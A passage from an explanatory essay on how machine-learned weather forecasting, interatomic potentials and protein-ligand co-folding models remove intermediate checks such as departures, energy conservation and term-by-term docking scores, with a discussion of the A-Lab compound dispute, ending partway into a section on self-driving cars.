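Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS replace the forecast model but keep data assimilation. Their developers trained them largely on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by running a modern assimilation system over old observations. The usual choice is ECMWF's ERA5. In daily use, ECMWF supplies AIFS with new initial conditions every six hours. AIFS has what Boucher, Alexe and colleagues call a "hard dependency on 4D-Var", so staff can still examine every departure.

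Weather centres can no longer see how much each physical process contributed to a forecast. In a physics-based model, a researcher who finds that a region is too warm can look up how much heat the model added there through sunlight, condensation or mixing. AIFS, a machine-learned model, outputs the next temperature field without that breakdown.

The fields are still useful for finding errors. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of Typhoon Saola from 2023. Two AI models, Pangu-Weather and GenCast, predicted the storm's track fairly well for the first few days but predicted its strength poorly. ERA5 has known errors in cyclone strength, which the models had probably learned. A small post-processing model recovered much of the skill in predicting maximum wind by using the forecast conditions around the storm, which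 shows that the forecast contained useful information about the storm's strength even though its wind field was wrong.

### Replacing data assimilation as well

Aardvark Weather, Huracan, FuXiWeather2 and AI-DOP all start from observations, but they differ in what people can inspect along the way.

| System | Main training targets | What people can inspect before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, AIFS | Analyses and reanalyses | Conventional analysis and all departures |
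| Aardvark Weather | ERA5 and station measurements | Learned gridded analysis |
| Huracan | ERA5 | Learned analysis on a 1° grid, in 48 versions |
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and direct measurements | Learned analysis and six-hour background on a 0.25° grid |
| AI-DOP | Observations only | Predicted instrument readings, but no analysis that the forecast must start from |

Microsoft's Huracan has one network for assimilation and another for forecasting. *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) describes training them with observations as inputs and the ERA5 reanalysis as the truth, and acknowledges that the system will therefore learn some biases of the conventional system that produced ERA5. Once trained, Huracan can run without any conventional analysis. It produces its own, which an auditor can compare with weather balloon measurements or ECMWF's analysis.

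*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a similar layout. The team scored it against direct measurements as well as ERA5, so that the measurements could correct some of ERA5's errors. They applied this score after every assimilation and forecasting step, which helps the analysis keep its physical meaning during joint training. Some of the satellite instruments were too new to have a long record, so the team used physical forward models to simulate what those instruments would have recorded in earlier years.

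Both systems use simpler quality control than ECMWF's. Huracan's developers removed readings with bad quality flags and brightness temperatures below 100 K or above 400 K. (Brightness temperature expresses radiation as the temperature of an object that would emit it.) A channel that reads 2 K too warm would pass that range check. Xu and colleagues add a statistical test for outliers that doesn't use the background. This test can miss an error that shifts all of an instrument's readings together, because none of them need stand out from the rest.

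An engineer could restore the missing check for FuXiWeather2. Its six-hour background contains temperature and humidity at 13 levels, which a physical forward model can turn into expected satellite readings. The engineer could then subtract these from the actual readings to calculate y − H(x_b) outside the network. The result would have the same definition as ECMWF's departure, but its quality would be limited by that of the learned background.

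ECMWF's more radical alternative is AI-DOP (Artificial Intelligence Direct Observation Prediction), which uses no model fields, observation operators or dynamical equations in training or operation (Burrows, 2025). Its first full version was *GraphDOP* (2024), a network that learns to predict future instrument readings from past ones.

GraphDOP's encoder turns observations into a latent representation, its processor moves this forward in time, and its decoder turns the result into predicted readings. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) studies a version whose latent representation has 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 points around the globe, or about 41 million in total. The designers didn't define any of these numbers as a temperature or a wind.

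AI-DOP can still be used to make maps. Its decoder can predict a reading at any location, even one without an instrument, as ECMWF's *An update on AI-DOP* explains, so predicting the temperature at every point on a grid gives a temperature map. Researchers used a related model, AIFS-DOP, to produce atmospheric states for every six hours from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*.

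Such a map may be accurate without being the forecast's starting point. If the processor continues from the latent representation, changing the temperature on the map doesn't change the forecast. GraphDOP is a partial exception. It takes three-hour steps in latent space, but ECMWF describes how its developers also fed predicted observations back in as inputs during the last phase of training. When the model runs that way, an engineer can change the predicted readings between one forecast and the next and see how the next forecast changes.

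A system trained without a conventional model's data can still produce an analysis, meaning a map of current weather conditions. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system that learns only from observations. One network learns to map conditions near the ground, and a second learns to forecast those maps. The team tested the maps against weather stations kept out of training. At those stations, typical temperature errors were 5.9% lower than in the US weather service's analysis, and wind errors were 17.5% lower.

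Held-out stations also make the forecast scores more convincing. Ni and colleagues report that Huracan was as good as ECMWF's ensemble, or within 2% of it, on 559 of 697 combinations of variable and forecast length. They judged each system against its own analysis, which is a reasonable way to avoid favouring either one, but the scores miss any error that a system's forecast and analysis share. Zhao and colleagues scored ObsCast against both analyses and stations and reached broadly the same conclusions, with one exception. In the station test, ObsCast's temperature forecasts were slightly worse than the leading US regional model's after 14 hours.

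In June 2025, Burrows reported that AI-DOP's upper-air forecasts were one to two days behind those of ECMWF's established systems, although some of its surface forecasts were comparable. FuXiWeather2, which keeps an analysis, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 91% of the measures that Xu and colleagues tested. This shows that a learned system can keep an analysis and still perform very well, but the systems differ in too many ways to show that keeping one causes better forecasts.

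### AI-DOP in real time

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) described a prototype that runs AI-DOP every day on incoming data. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, then starts its forecast. The prototype has two versions, with grid spacings of about 100 and 30 kilometres. Both use only some of the available instruments, including microwave and infrared sounders, weather stations, aircraft and radiosondes.

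The prototype gets its data from SAPP, the software that collects and prepares observations for 4D-Var. SAPP works in ten-minute cycles, so AI-DOP can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest readings. ECMWF thinks hourly or even half-hourly updates are possible. That speed is an advantage when a storm is developing quickly.

Both systems receive the same observations through SAPP, but 4D-Var later compares them with its background, and AI-DOP has no such background. ECMWF lists real-time quality control, gaps, delays, and planned or unplanned changes to the observing system as challenges. Such changes are common in its data log. In March 2026, all data from the S-NPP satellite went missing for eight days, and ECMWF began using a new instrument on Metop-D.

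AI-DOP's operators could use the list of faulty channels from 4D-Var's monitoring. That would be sensible while both systems run, but AI-DOP would then still depend on conventional assimilation for a safety check, even though its forecasts don't use 4D-Var's analysis.

### Could AI-DOP's own predictions reveal a faulty instrument?

AI-DOP already predicts what instruments will record, so its operators can subtract each prediction from the reading. Laloyaux and colleagues do this with GraphDOP's 12-hour forecasts. The difference should expose many sudden faults. If the moon disturbed an instrument's calibration again, the readings would probably scatter around AI-DOP's predictions much as they did around ECMWF's background in 2013.

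A bias that was present throughout training is harder to detect. Suppose a satellite channel always reads 0.5 K too warm, and the correct value is 250.0 K. An accurate background and a correct forward model would predict 250.0 K, so the reading of 250.5 K would leave a departure of 0.5 K. AI-DOP has learned what this instrument normally reports, so it predicts 250.5 K and the departure is zero.

This need not make the forecast worse. The network also learned from radiosondes and weather stations, so it can learn which air temperature goes with a reading of 250.5 K from that channel. Xu and colleagues rely on a similar effect in FuXiWeather2, giving the network each satellite's identity and viewing angle so that it can learn bias corrections without a separate correction step.

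Conventional systems correct biases too, and their corrected departures can also be close to zero. But the correction is a number that people can monitor, and Dahoui lists it among the quantities that ECMWF's automatic checker monitors. If a channel's correction grows from 0.5 K to 0.9 K over a year, an engineer can see the instrument getting worse, whereas a correction spread across a network's weights leaves no such record.

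A drift that starts after training should be easier to notice, because the network's weights are fixed and still reflect the old bias. However, its inputs include recent readings from the same drifting instrument, so it may predict that the next ones will be just as warm. The departure would then understate the drift, by an amount that depends on how much the network relied on other instruments. ECMWF could measure the effect by adding an artificial drift to one channel in old data and checking how much of it appeared in AI-DOP's departures.

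Engineers could also look for learned biases by having the network predict what two satellites carrying the same type of instrument would measure at the same place, time and viewing angle. A consistent difference between the predictions would suggest that the network had learned a difference between the instruments. This comparison would miss a bias shared by both instruments, but radiosondes could help reveal it, since ECMWF already uses direct measurements to detect satellite biases.

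Departures from AI-DOP's predictions could therefore serve some of the same purposes as background departures, and Alexe lists real-time quality control as a possible use for the system. They are a weaker check on long-standing biases because the model was trained on observations from the same instruments. ECMWF can compare the two kinds of departure for as long as it runs 4D-Var. A weather service that ran only AI-DOP would need another independent reference.

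### Which observations helped the forecast?

A departure shows that an observation differed from the forecast, but the forecast may have been wrong. Weather centres also use Forecast Sensitivity-based Observation Impact (FSOI) to estimate whether each observation made the forecast better or worse. The older method is to remove an instrument, rerun the system over a long period and compare the results, whereas FSOI does not require a rerun for each observation.

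It starts with the squared forecast error

e(x) = (M(x) − x_ref)ᵀC(M(x) − x_ref)

where M(x) is the forecast from starting state x, x_ref is the reference used to judge it, and C sets which errors count. The change in error from using the observations is approximately

e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b)ᵀ[M_bᵀC(M(x_b) − x_ref) + M_aᵀC(M(x_a) − x_ref)]

where x_a is the analysis. M_bᵀ and M_aᵀ are adjoints, which trace a forecast error back to the starting values that influenced it.

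Suppose a model predicts a town's temperature tomorrow by averaging today's temperatures at stations A and B. An earlier forecast gave 10 °C for both stations today, but A reads 12 °C and B reads 9 °C. Using these readings changes the prediction for the town from 10 °C to 10.5 °C, and the actual temperature turns out to be 11 °C. The squared error therefore falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −0.75. To divide this change between the stations, FSOI multiplies each reading's departure from the earlier forecast (+2 for A, −1 for B) by the station's weight in the average (0.5) and by the sum of the prediction errors without and with the readings (−1 and −0.5, which sum to −1.5). The result is −1.5 for A, whose reading reduced the error, and +0.75 for B, whose reading increased it.

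Engineers have to write and maintain the adjoint code for a physics-based model. For a neural network, they can calculate these sensitivities with automatic differentiation, which developers already use to train the network. Laloyaux and colleagues applied automatic differentiation to GraphDOP's inputs. They used the actual readings as x_a and GraphDOP's earlier predictions of those readings as x_b, so they didn't need an atmospheric analysis.

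Most types of data reduced the error of GraphDOP's 12-hour forecasts, but two ATMS channels increased it on average. Both respond to a mixture of the ground and the air above it, which the team thinks may be harder for the network to interpret.

The sensitivities also made meteorological sense in several cases. For the temperature on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most influential satellite readings lay to the west, where the prevailing winds come from. In November 2022, the former Hurricane Martin reached Ireland. The readings that most influenced the pressure forecast there lay slightly west of Ireland for the one-day forecast and further west for the two- and three-day forecasts. These examples are good evidence that GraphDOP had learned something about how weather moves. Laloyaux and colleagues are more cautious about the mechanism and call parts of their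 interpretation "arguably speculations".

They also used a smaller version of GraphDOP, with fewer instruments than the one built for the best forecasts, so that the calculations would fit on a single graphics processor. The larger model may use its observations differently.

FSOI can also give a good observation a bad score because the model is biased. GraphDOP was a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada. A correct reading that was colder than the model predicted could reinforce this bias and make the forecast worse. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest using FSOI for quality control but had not yet tried it. A system that simply rejected observations with bad scores might remove accurate thermometers and keep the cold bias.

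FSOI also needs a trustworthy reference. If a satellite always reads 0.5 K too warm, its readings today will help predict its equally warm readings tomorrow, so it will appear to improve the forecast when the score is based on those readings. Laloyaux and colleagues could avoid some of this problem by scoring only the forecasts at radiosondes. In a test around Antarctica, radiosonde temperatures contributed more to a one-day forecast than individual satellite channels did, but some satellite channels became more important after four days.

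### Physical balance and the growth of small errors

An auditor can also check whether the fields in a forecast agree with one another. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the average temperature between two pressure levels determines the vertical distance between them. The layer from 1,000 to 500 hectopascals, which contains roughly the lower half of the atmosphere's mass, thickens by about 20 metres for each degree of warming. If a forecast warms that layer by 2 degrees but thickens it by only 20 metres, at least one of the temperature and height fields is wrong.

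The relationship between pressure and wind provides a similar test. Away from the equator and the ground, large-scale winds are usually close to geostrophic balance, in which the pressure force balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 45° latitude, if the height of a pressure surface falls by 60 metres over 500 kilometres, the balanced wind is about 11 metres per second. Real winds deviate from this balance, especially around strong storms, so an auditor would compare the deviations in a forecast with those in a trusted analysis.

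These tests work on any system that outputs the relevant fields, including AI-DOP. They may be particularly useful for Huracan, which Ni and colleagues found was better at temperature and humidity than at pressure and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces). Separate scores for temperature and geopotential can't show whether the two agree.

A forecast can pass a test of geostrophic balance and still be unrealistic. Suppose a storm has an equal chance of hitting either of two towns with winds of 20 metres per second, while the other stays calm. Predicting 10 metres per second for both gives a squared error of 100 at each town. Predicting the full storm at one town gives an average squared error of 200 at each, because the forecast is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 metres per second at both towns the other half. Training on squared error therefore favours the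 weak, blurred storm, as Beucler and colleagues explain. Geostrophic balance is a linear relation, so the average of two balanced states is also balanced, and an auditor would have to check wind strength or the amount of fine detail to notice the problem.

A model can also score well while responding unrealistically to small errors. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the weather, an effect known as the butterfly effect. If an error of 0.01 degrees doubled every six hours, it would exceed one degree in under two days. Beucler and colleagues report that this growth is muted or absent in some models trained on reanalyses. They attribute the problem partly to the analyses themselves and to how assimilation systems estimate the starting state.

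An ordinary forecast score compares a forecast with what happened, so it doesn't test how the forecast would have changed from a slightly different starting state. An ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to show the range of possible weather, may not reveal this either. Some AI ensembles start every forecast from the same state and use random inputs to make the forecasts differ. Their spread can match the usual forecast error even if the model barely reacts to small changes in the starting state.

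The direct test of a forecast's sensitivity to its starting state is to change that state slightly, rerun the forecast and measure how quickly the two runs separate. With AIFS or Huracan, a researcher can change the temperature in one place by 0.01 degrees. With AI-DOP, the researcher has to change instrument readings, and it is harder to choose changes that together match one small, physically consistent change in the air.

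Muted growth also limits what FSOI can show, because automatic differentiation measures how the network responds to an observation rather than how the atmosphere does. If the network responds too weakly to small changes, FSOI will underestimate how much a small error in that observation could have mattered in the real atmosphere. Beucler and colleagues do cite studies in which sensitivities from neural networks matched known physical patterns for extreme events.

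## Which checks disappear when chemical models predict forces or structures directly?

Like a weather forecast, a simulation of atoms moves a starting state forward in small steps. Chemists can check the simulation more strictly than a forecast, because the total energy of an isolated group of atoms should not change. Some newer models predict the forces on atoms without deriving them from an energy, which removes the guarantee that total energy stays constant. In drug design, other models predict where a molecule will sit on a protein without adding up the interactions that would hold it there.

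### Why the energy should stay constant

In the conventional chain, a quantum-mechanical method such as density functional theory (DFT) calculates the potential energy V of a set of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of that energy,

Fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the position of atom i. The force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. Molecular dynamics software uses the forces to move the atoms over a very short time, typically about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), then calculates new forces and repeats. Some runs need millions of steps. The cost of DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so chemists increasingly use neural networks trained on DFT results instead.

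The total energy E is V plus the energy of motion, and it changes at the rate

dE/dt = Σᵢ vᵢ · (Fᵢ + ∂V/∂rᵢ)

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i. If the forces are the negative gradient of V, the terms in the brackets cancel and E stays constant. A researcher can therefore plot E during a run. If it climbs steadily, the time step may be too long, the code may have a bug, or the energy may jump where it should be smooth. The test needs no laboratory measurement and no further DFT.

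It can also expose poor training. In tests on silicon, *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) compared a fully trained network with an earlier, undertrained checkpoint of the same design. Energy drifted by thousandths of a millielectronvolt (meV) per atom per picosecond (1,000 femtoseconds) with the fully trained network, and more than 100 times as fast with the undertrained one.

A simulation will still conserve energy if the network has learned an energy function that is smooth but wrong. Constant energy shows that the simulation has followed the model correctly, but chemists need other evidence that the model describes the real material.

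### Forces without an energy

Getting forces from an energy requires an extra backward pass through the network. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, says this method takes two to three times as long as predicting the forces directly. It adds that direct models sometimes have lower errors on standard tests, perhaps because they can fit energies and forces separately. The disadvantage is that the forces they predict may not be consistent with any energy.

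Suppose a network predicts that an atom on a flat surface feels the force F = k(−y, x), which circles the origin. On a circle of radius r, the force has strength kr and always points along the path. One loop has length 2πr, so the force adds 2πkr² of energy. With k = 0.1 eV/Å² and r = 0.5 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), that is 0.16 eV, about six times the thermal energy at room temperature. The atom is back where it started, so its potential energy can't have changed, and the added energy has no physical source. A loop in the opposite direction would lose the same amount, but the force pushes the atom in the direction that gains energy.

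A researcher can detect such a swirl without running a simulation. If forces come from an energy, moving an atom slightly along y changes the x-force by as much as moving it the same distance along x changes the y-force. In the example, the two changes have opposite signs, −k and +k. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, extend this comparison to every pair of coordinates and summarize it in a score λ, which is 0 for forces derived from an energy and 1 for the pure swirl.

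For four direct-force models applied to water, λ was between 0.004 and 0.032. These values are small, but they are averages, and between atoms about 6 Å apart the inconsistent part was comparable in size to the whole interaction. Chemists often want to study slow movements that involve many atoms, and these movements depend on such distant interactions.

The team then simulated liquid water with two versions of one network, trained on the same data. One version derived its forces from an energy and the other predicted them directly. The direct version's average force error was about 30% higher (24.8 meV/Å, against 19.4 for the energy-based version). In a constant-energy run, the energy-based version kept the water close to its starting temperature, while the direct version heated it by about 7 degrees per picosecond, enough to take it from room temperature past its boiling point in about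 ten picoseconds. ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct model not trained on this water data, heated the water about ten times faster than the direct version of the network did.

### How corrections can hide the fault

Researchers often hold simulations at a constant temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes kinetic energy. With a direct-force model, the thermostat can make the temperature look right when the simulation is wrong. When Bigi and colleagues ran ORB-v2 with a thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together, the average temperature came within about 1 degree of the 300 K target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. At equilibrium, they should have the same temperature.

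A stronger kind of thermostat, which corrects each atom separately, brought both elements close to 300 K but slowed the water's diffusion to about a fifth of its normal rate. The simulation must then run longer to sample the same variety of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. An auditor can still find the fault by checking each element's temperature or by adding up the heat the thermostat has removed.

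Software can also rescale the atoms' speeds to hold the total energy constant. Bigi and colleagues found that this stopped the runaway heating but left large errors in the motion. Rescaling also makes the energy plot useless as a test, because the total energy will look constant however bad the forces are.

The same problem affects *FlashMD* (2025), which skips forces and predicts the atoms' positions and velocities after a stride that replaces tens of ordinary steps. The paper suggests energy rescaling or thermostats to control any drift. *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps the mathematical structure of the equations of motion. In its tests, the energy, including heat exchanged with the thermostat, stayed close to that of a conventional simulation except for water with 16-femtosecond steps, where the method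 failed and the failure was visible in the energy record.

### What accuracy scores miss

A constructed example in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) shows why ordinary test scores can't replace these checks. It compares two models of a pair of atoms. Model A has a slightly wrong energy and derives its forces from it. Model B has the exact energy but uses A's forces. Their force errors are identical and B has the lower energy error, so B would rank higher on a leaderboard even though its forces, unlike A's, don't match its energy.

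Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with real models in *MatCalc*. They tested two versions of Orb that were trained on the same data and differ only in how they obtain forces. They also tested eqV2, another direct-force model.

| | Orb, gradient forces | Orb, direct forces | eqV2, direct forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between forces and energy (eV/Å) | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
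| Energy drift in silicon (meV per atom per picosecond) | Under 0.0001 | 4.5 | −0.013 |
| Error in formation energy (meV per atom) | 36 | 34 | 25 |
| Error in bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness (GPa) | 15 | 48 | 33 |
| Typical error in thermal conductivity | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 8 |

The direct models predict formation energies at least as accurately as the gradient model, so checking those energies would not reveal a problem. The direct version of Orb fails the drift test, but eqV2 would pass it, even though its thermal conductivity predictions are by far the worst. Comparing the forces with the energy reveals a mismatch in both models, although some of eqV2's may come from rounding, because Liu and colleagues ran it at lower numerical precision. The mismatch in the direct Orb model is about the same size as the 0.05 eV/Å force in the swirl example.

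Predictions of thermal conductivity suffer most because it depends on how the forces change as atoms move. A network can predict each force fairly well and still get those changes wrong, so an auditor would want more than one test. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) recommends measuring both the work done around closed loops and the energy drift, and warns against judging simulations that use thermostats by energy conservation alone.

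### How developers now use direct forces

The best argument for predicting forces directly is that it is faster and uses less memory. Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, report that their fastest direct model evaluates a system of 1,000 atoms about 217 times a second, compared with 41 for the equivalent gradient model. It could also handle 100,000 atoms on one graphics processor, where their gradient models ran out of memory. Their direct models predicted thermal conductivity much better than ORB-v2 had. They think the right choice depends on the task and released both kinds.

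Bigi and colleagues propose combining direct forces with gradient forces, which are derived from an energy. Developers can train a network on direct forces first, which is quicker, and then fine-tune it to produce gradient forces. A network that produces both can use direct forces at every step of a simulation and correct them with gradient forces every M steps. If gradient forces take F times as long to compute, the run takes 1 + (F − 1)/M times as long as one with direct forces alone. For F = 2 and M = 8, that is 12.5% longer. In practice the slowdown was about 20%, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a run with only gradient forces. Researchers can also monitor the difference between the two kinds of force during the run.

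Several later systems follow parts of this approach. Meta's UMA models (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025, *UMA*) start with direct forces and then switch to gradients. Only the largest, which its developers call a proof of principle, still predicts forces directly. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the mixed scheme and adds a procedure that rewinds the simulation when the two models' predictions disagree.

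Bigi's group has since trained a much larger network, with 730 million parameters, on large materials datasets. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) conclude that accurate direct models can settle atoms into stable arrangements with few problems. But direct models often do worse in use than gradient models with matching test scores, and the team considers gradient models safer for calculating vibrations.

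### Predicting how a drug binds

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. The traditional method is docking, which *TEMPL* describes as a search method combined with a scoring function. The chemist starts with a protein structure and usually identifies a pocket. The program tries many positions, or poses, in that pocket and scores each one. A physics-based score sums terms for contact between atoms, hydrogen bonds and electric attraction.

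Suppose a docking program gives a ligand's pose a score of −9, where lower is better: −5 from electric attraction, −3 from contact and −1 from hydrogen bonds. If a mutation removes the protein's charged groups, the electric term becomes zero and the score rises to −4. The total may be wrong, and docking programs are known for ranking poses unreliably, but the chemist can inspect each term and see which interaction held the ligand in place.

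Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 use a protein's amino-acid sequence and a ligand's chemical formula to predict the positions of all the atoms together, along with confidence scores. They are much more accurate than earlier methods on standard tests, where success means placing the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a success rate of about 81% for AlphaFold 3, against 38% for the best earlier method, when neither is told where the binding pocket is. Given the pocket, AlphaFold 3 exceeds 93% and the docking program AutoDock Vina reaches about 60%.

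A chemist can still check the predicted structure for overlapping atoms or calculate its energy. But the model's confidence score has no separate terms for contacts, hydrogen bonds and charges, so the chemist can't see whether those interactions influenced the prediction.

Masters and colleagues tested this by damaging the ATP-binding pocket of CDK2, a human protein. ATP is a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy. They changed 11 amino acids in the pocket in three ways and gave the new sequences to four co-folding models. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

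| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four models find the known binding mode |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep the binding mode |
| All 11 replaced by bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Two models leave ATP fully inside; the others move it but still favour the pocket |
| Each replaced by a dissimilar amino acid | 0% | ATP stays in the pocket, with little change of pose |

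The glycine result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation also kept ATP bound 42% of the time. The other two changes are stronger evidence. Some predictions had overlapping protein and ligand atoms. Three of the four models also kept an inhibitor in the altered pocket of MEK1, a second protein that was not in their training data.

The team then altered the pockets in a standard set of 285 protein–ligand complexes. More than half of those that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly kept the same pose after each kind of damage. Even among predictions with confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the original pose, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

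Changing the ligand gave more varied results. The team replaced ATP's negative phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand out once it had three of these groups, while the other two models' predictions barely changed. In another protein, the team blocked glucose's hydrogen bonds by adding methyl groups one at a time. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 responded to the change but predicted the wrong effect.

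The models' input may explain part of this. Besides the sequence, they use an alignment of related proteins. Mutating a few amino acids probably won't change which relatives the search finds, so much of the input will still describe the undamaged protein.

The main reference for the damaged pockets was simulation, since nobody had measured whether these altered proteins bind. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with experimental crystal structures for 6,967 pairs of normal and mutant proteins, each pair differing by a single mutation. They did not test ligand binding. The correlation between predicted and measured changes at the mutation site was about 0.55 overall, but only about 0.2 for mutations that caused large changes.

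### Similarity to the training data

If a co-folding model often repeats poses from its training data, its accuracy should fall on complexes unlike any it was trained on. To check this, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021.

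Each complex's similarity to the training data was calculated by multiplying how much of the pocket matched by how closely the ligand's pose matched in shape and chemistry. For example, an 80% pocket match and a 50% ligand overlap give a similarity of 40. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell.

To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the team docked each ligand back into its own experimentally measured protein structure. Docking did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases was no more difficult. Docking had an unfair advantage over co-folding in this test because it received the correct shape of the pocket, which a real project often lacks.

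In another comparison, which used hardly any physics, the team found the most similar training complex and copied its ligand's position, with small adjustments. For familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when the team judged only the ligand's position. The copying method had help choosing the right example and the best of 25 poses, but it shows how much of a high score a model could get from remembered examples. About three-quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses had a similarity above 50, as did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, a popular earlier benchmark.

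Tests of physical plausibility don't reveal the problem, because a ligand can be in the wrong position and still be physically plausible. Among successful predictions, the share with valid geometry and energy was about 67% for less familiar complexes and 72% for more familiar ones, a difference within the uncertainty. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses physical terms to steer its predictions, fixed most of the invalid structures but was no better at finding the correct pose.

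Confidence scores help somewhat. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, where guessing would score 50%, Boltz-1's confidence separated them correctly 70–90% of the time. The other three models stayed below 75%. The scores are also on different scales. The best cutoff was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a chemist can't apply one model's cutoff to another.

Newer training data did not solve the problem either. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on unfamiliar ones. Returning to docking for the last stage doesn't automatically help. When the team docked ligands into protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, the results still depended on similarity to the training data, and for familiar complexes they were worse than AlphaFold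 3's own.

Despite these results, co-folding can still be useful for new molecules. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, describe a new protein designed to bind the drug exatecan, for which the main structure databases had no entry. Its designers alternated between AlphaFold 3 and a program that redesigned the sequence. They could test whether the protein did bind in a laboratory, though, which matters because many designs with high confidence scores fail to bind. Lu and Huang also cite an analysis of 3,766 designed binders in which physics-based measures improved on confidence scores alone. Calculating interactions after the prediction can therefore recover some evidence, but it can't explain why the model predicted that pose.

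### Re-examining the A-Lab's compounds

Chemists can check an answer more thoroughly when the system saves the measurement behind it. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. As first published, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

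After each attempt, the A-Lab shone X-rays on the powder and recorded its diffraction pattern, the angles at which the X-rays scattered. Software then used the pattern to identify the compounds and estimate how much of the target was present. This intermediate result can be checked because the physics of diffraction is well understood. Anyone with a proposed crystal structure can calculate the pattern it should produce and compare it with the measured one. The team published its patterns, so other chemists could do this without making the compounds again.

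They could check, for example, whether the atoms were in the predicted order. Suppose a crystal has layers 4 Å apart and is predicted to have two metals in alternating layers, so that the structure repeats every 8 Å. By Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the X-ray wavelength and d is the repeat distance, X-rays of 1.54 Å should produce peaks at scattering angles (2θ) of about 11° and 22°. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, so the repeat distance is 4 Å and the 11° peak disappears. The mixed version may be a compound that chemists already know.

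In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, two more than the headline count, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with the disordered arrangement. They blamed unreliable automatic fitting of the patterns and predictions that assumed each element occupied its own place in the crystal.

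Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make and measure the powders, but it does not support the claim that the compounds were new, because that claim depended on the software's analysis.

The X-ray patterns can't always show whether two metals are ordered. If the metals scatter X-rays almost equally, the extra peak will be too faint, and chemists will need another measurement, such as neutron diffraction. If the A-Lab had reported only "success" or "failure" for each target, critics could have questioned whether the compounds were plausible, but they would have had to remake the powders to find out what was in them.

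## What do investigators and engineers lose when one network controls a car or a fusion plasma?

Chemists could re-examine the A-Lab's claims because the laboratory published its X-ray patterns. Crash investigators depend even more on saved records, since they can't repeat a crash. A self-driving car whose software runs in stages can record the objects it detected and where it expected them to go, while a car controlled by one network may record little more than video, steering and braking. Engineers who control fusion plasmas have made a similar switch to one network, but they have kept a better way to check the result.

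### The staged driving system

In the staged design, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Each later stage uses the previous stage's output.

| Stage | What it passes on | How an engineer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Images and distances | Measure the distance to a board at a known position |
| Object detection | Objects and their classes, such as "pedestrian" | Count the pedestrians it misses in images that people have labelled |
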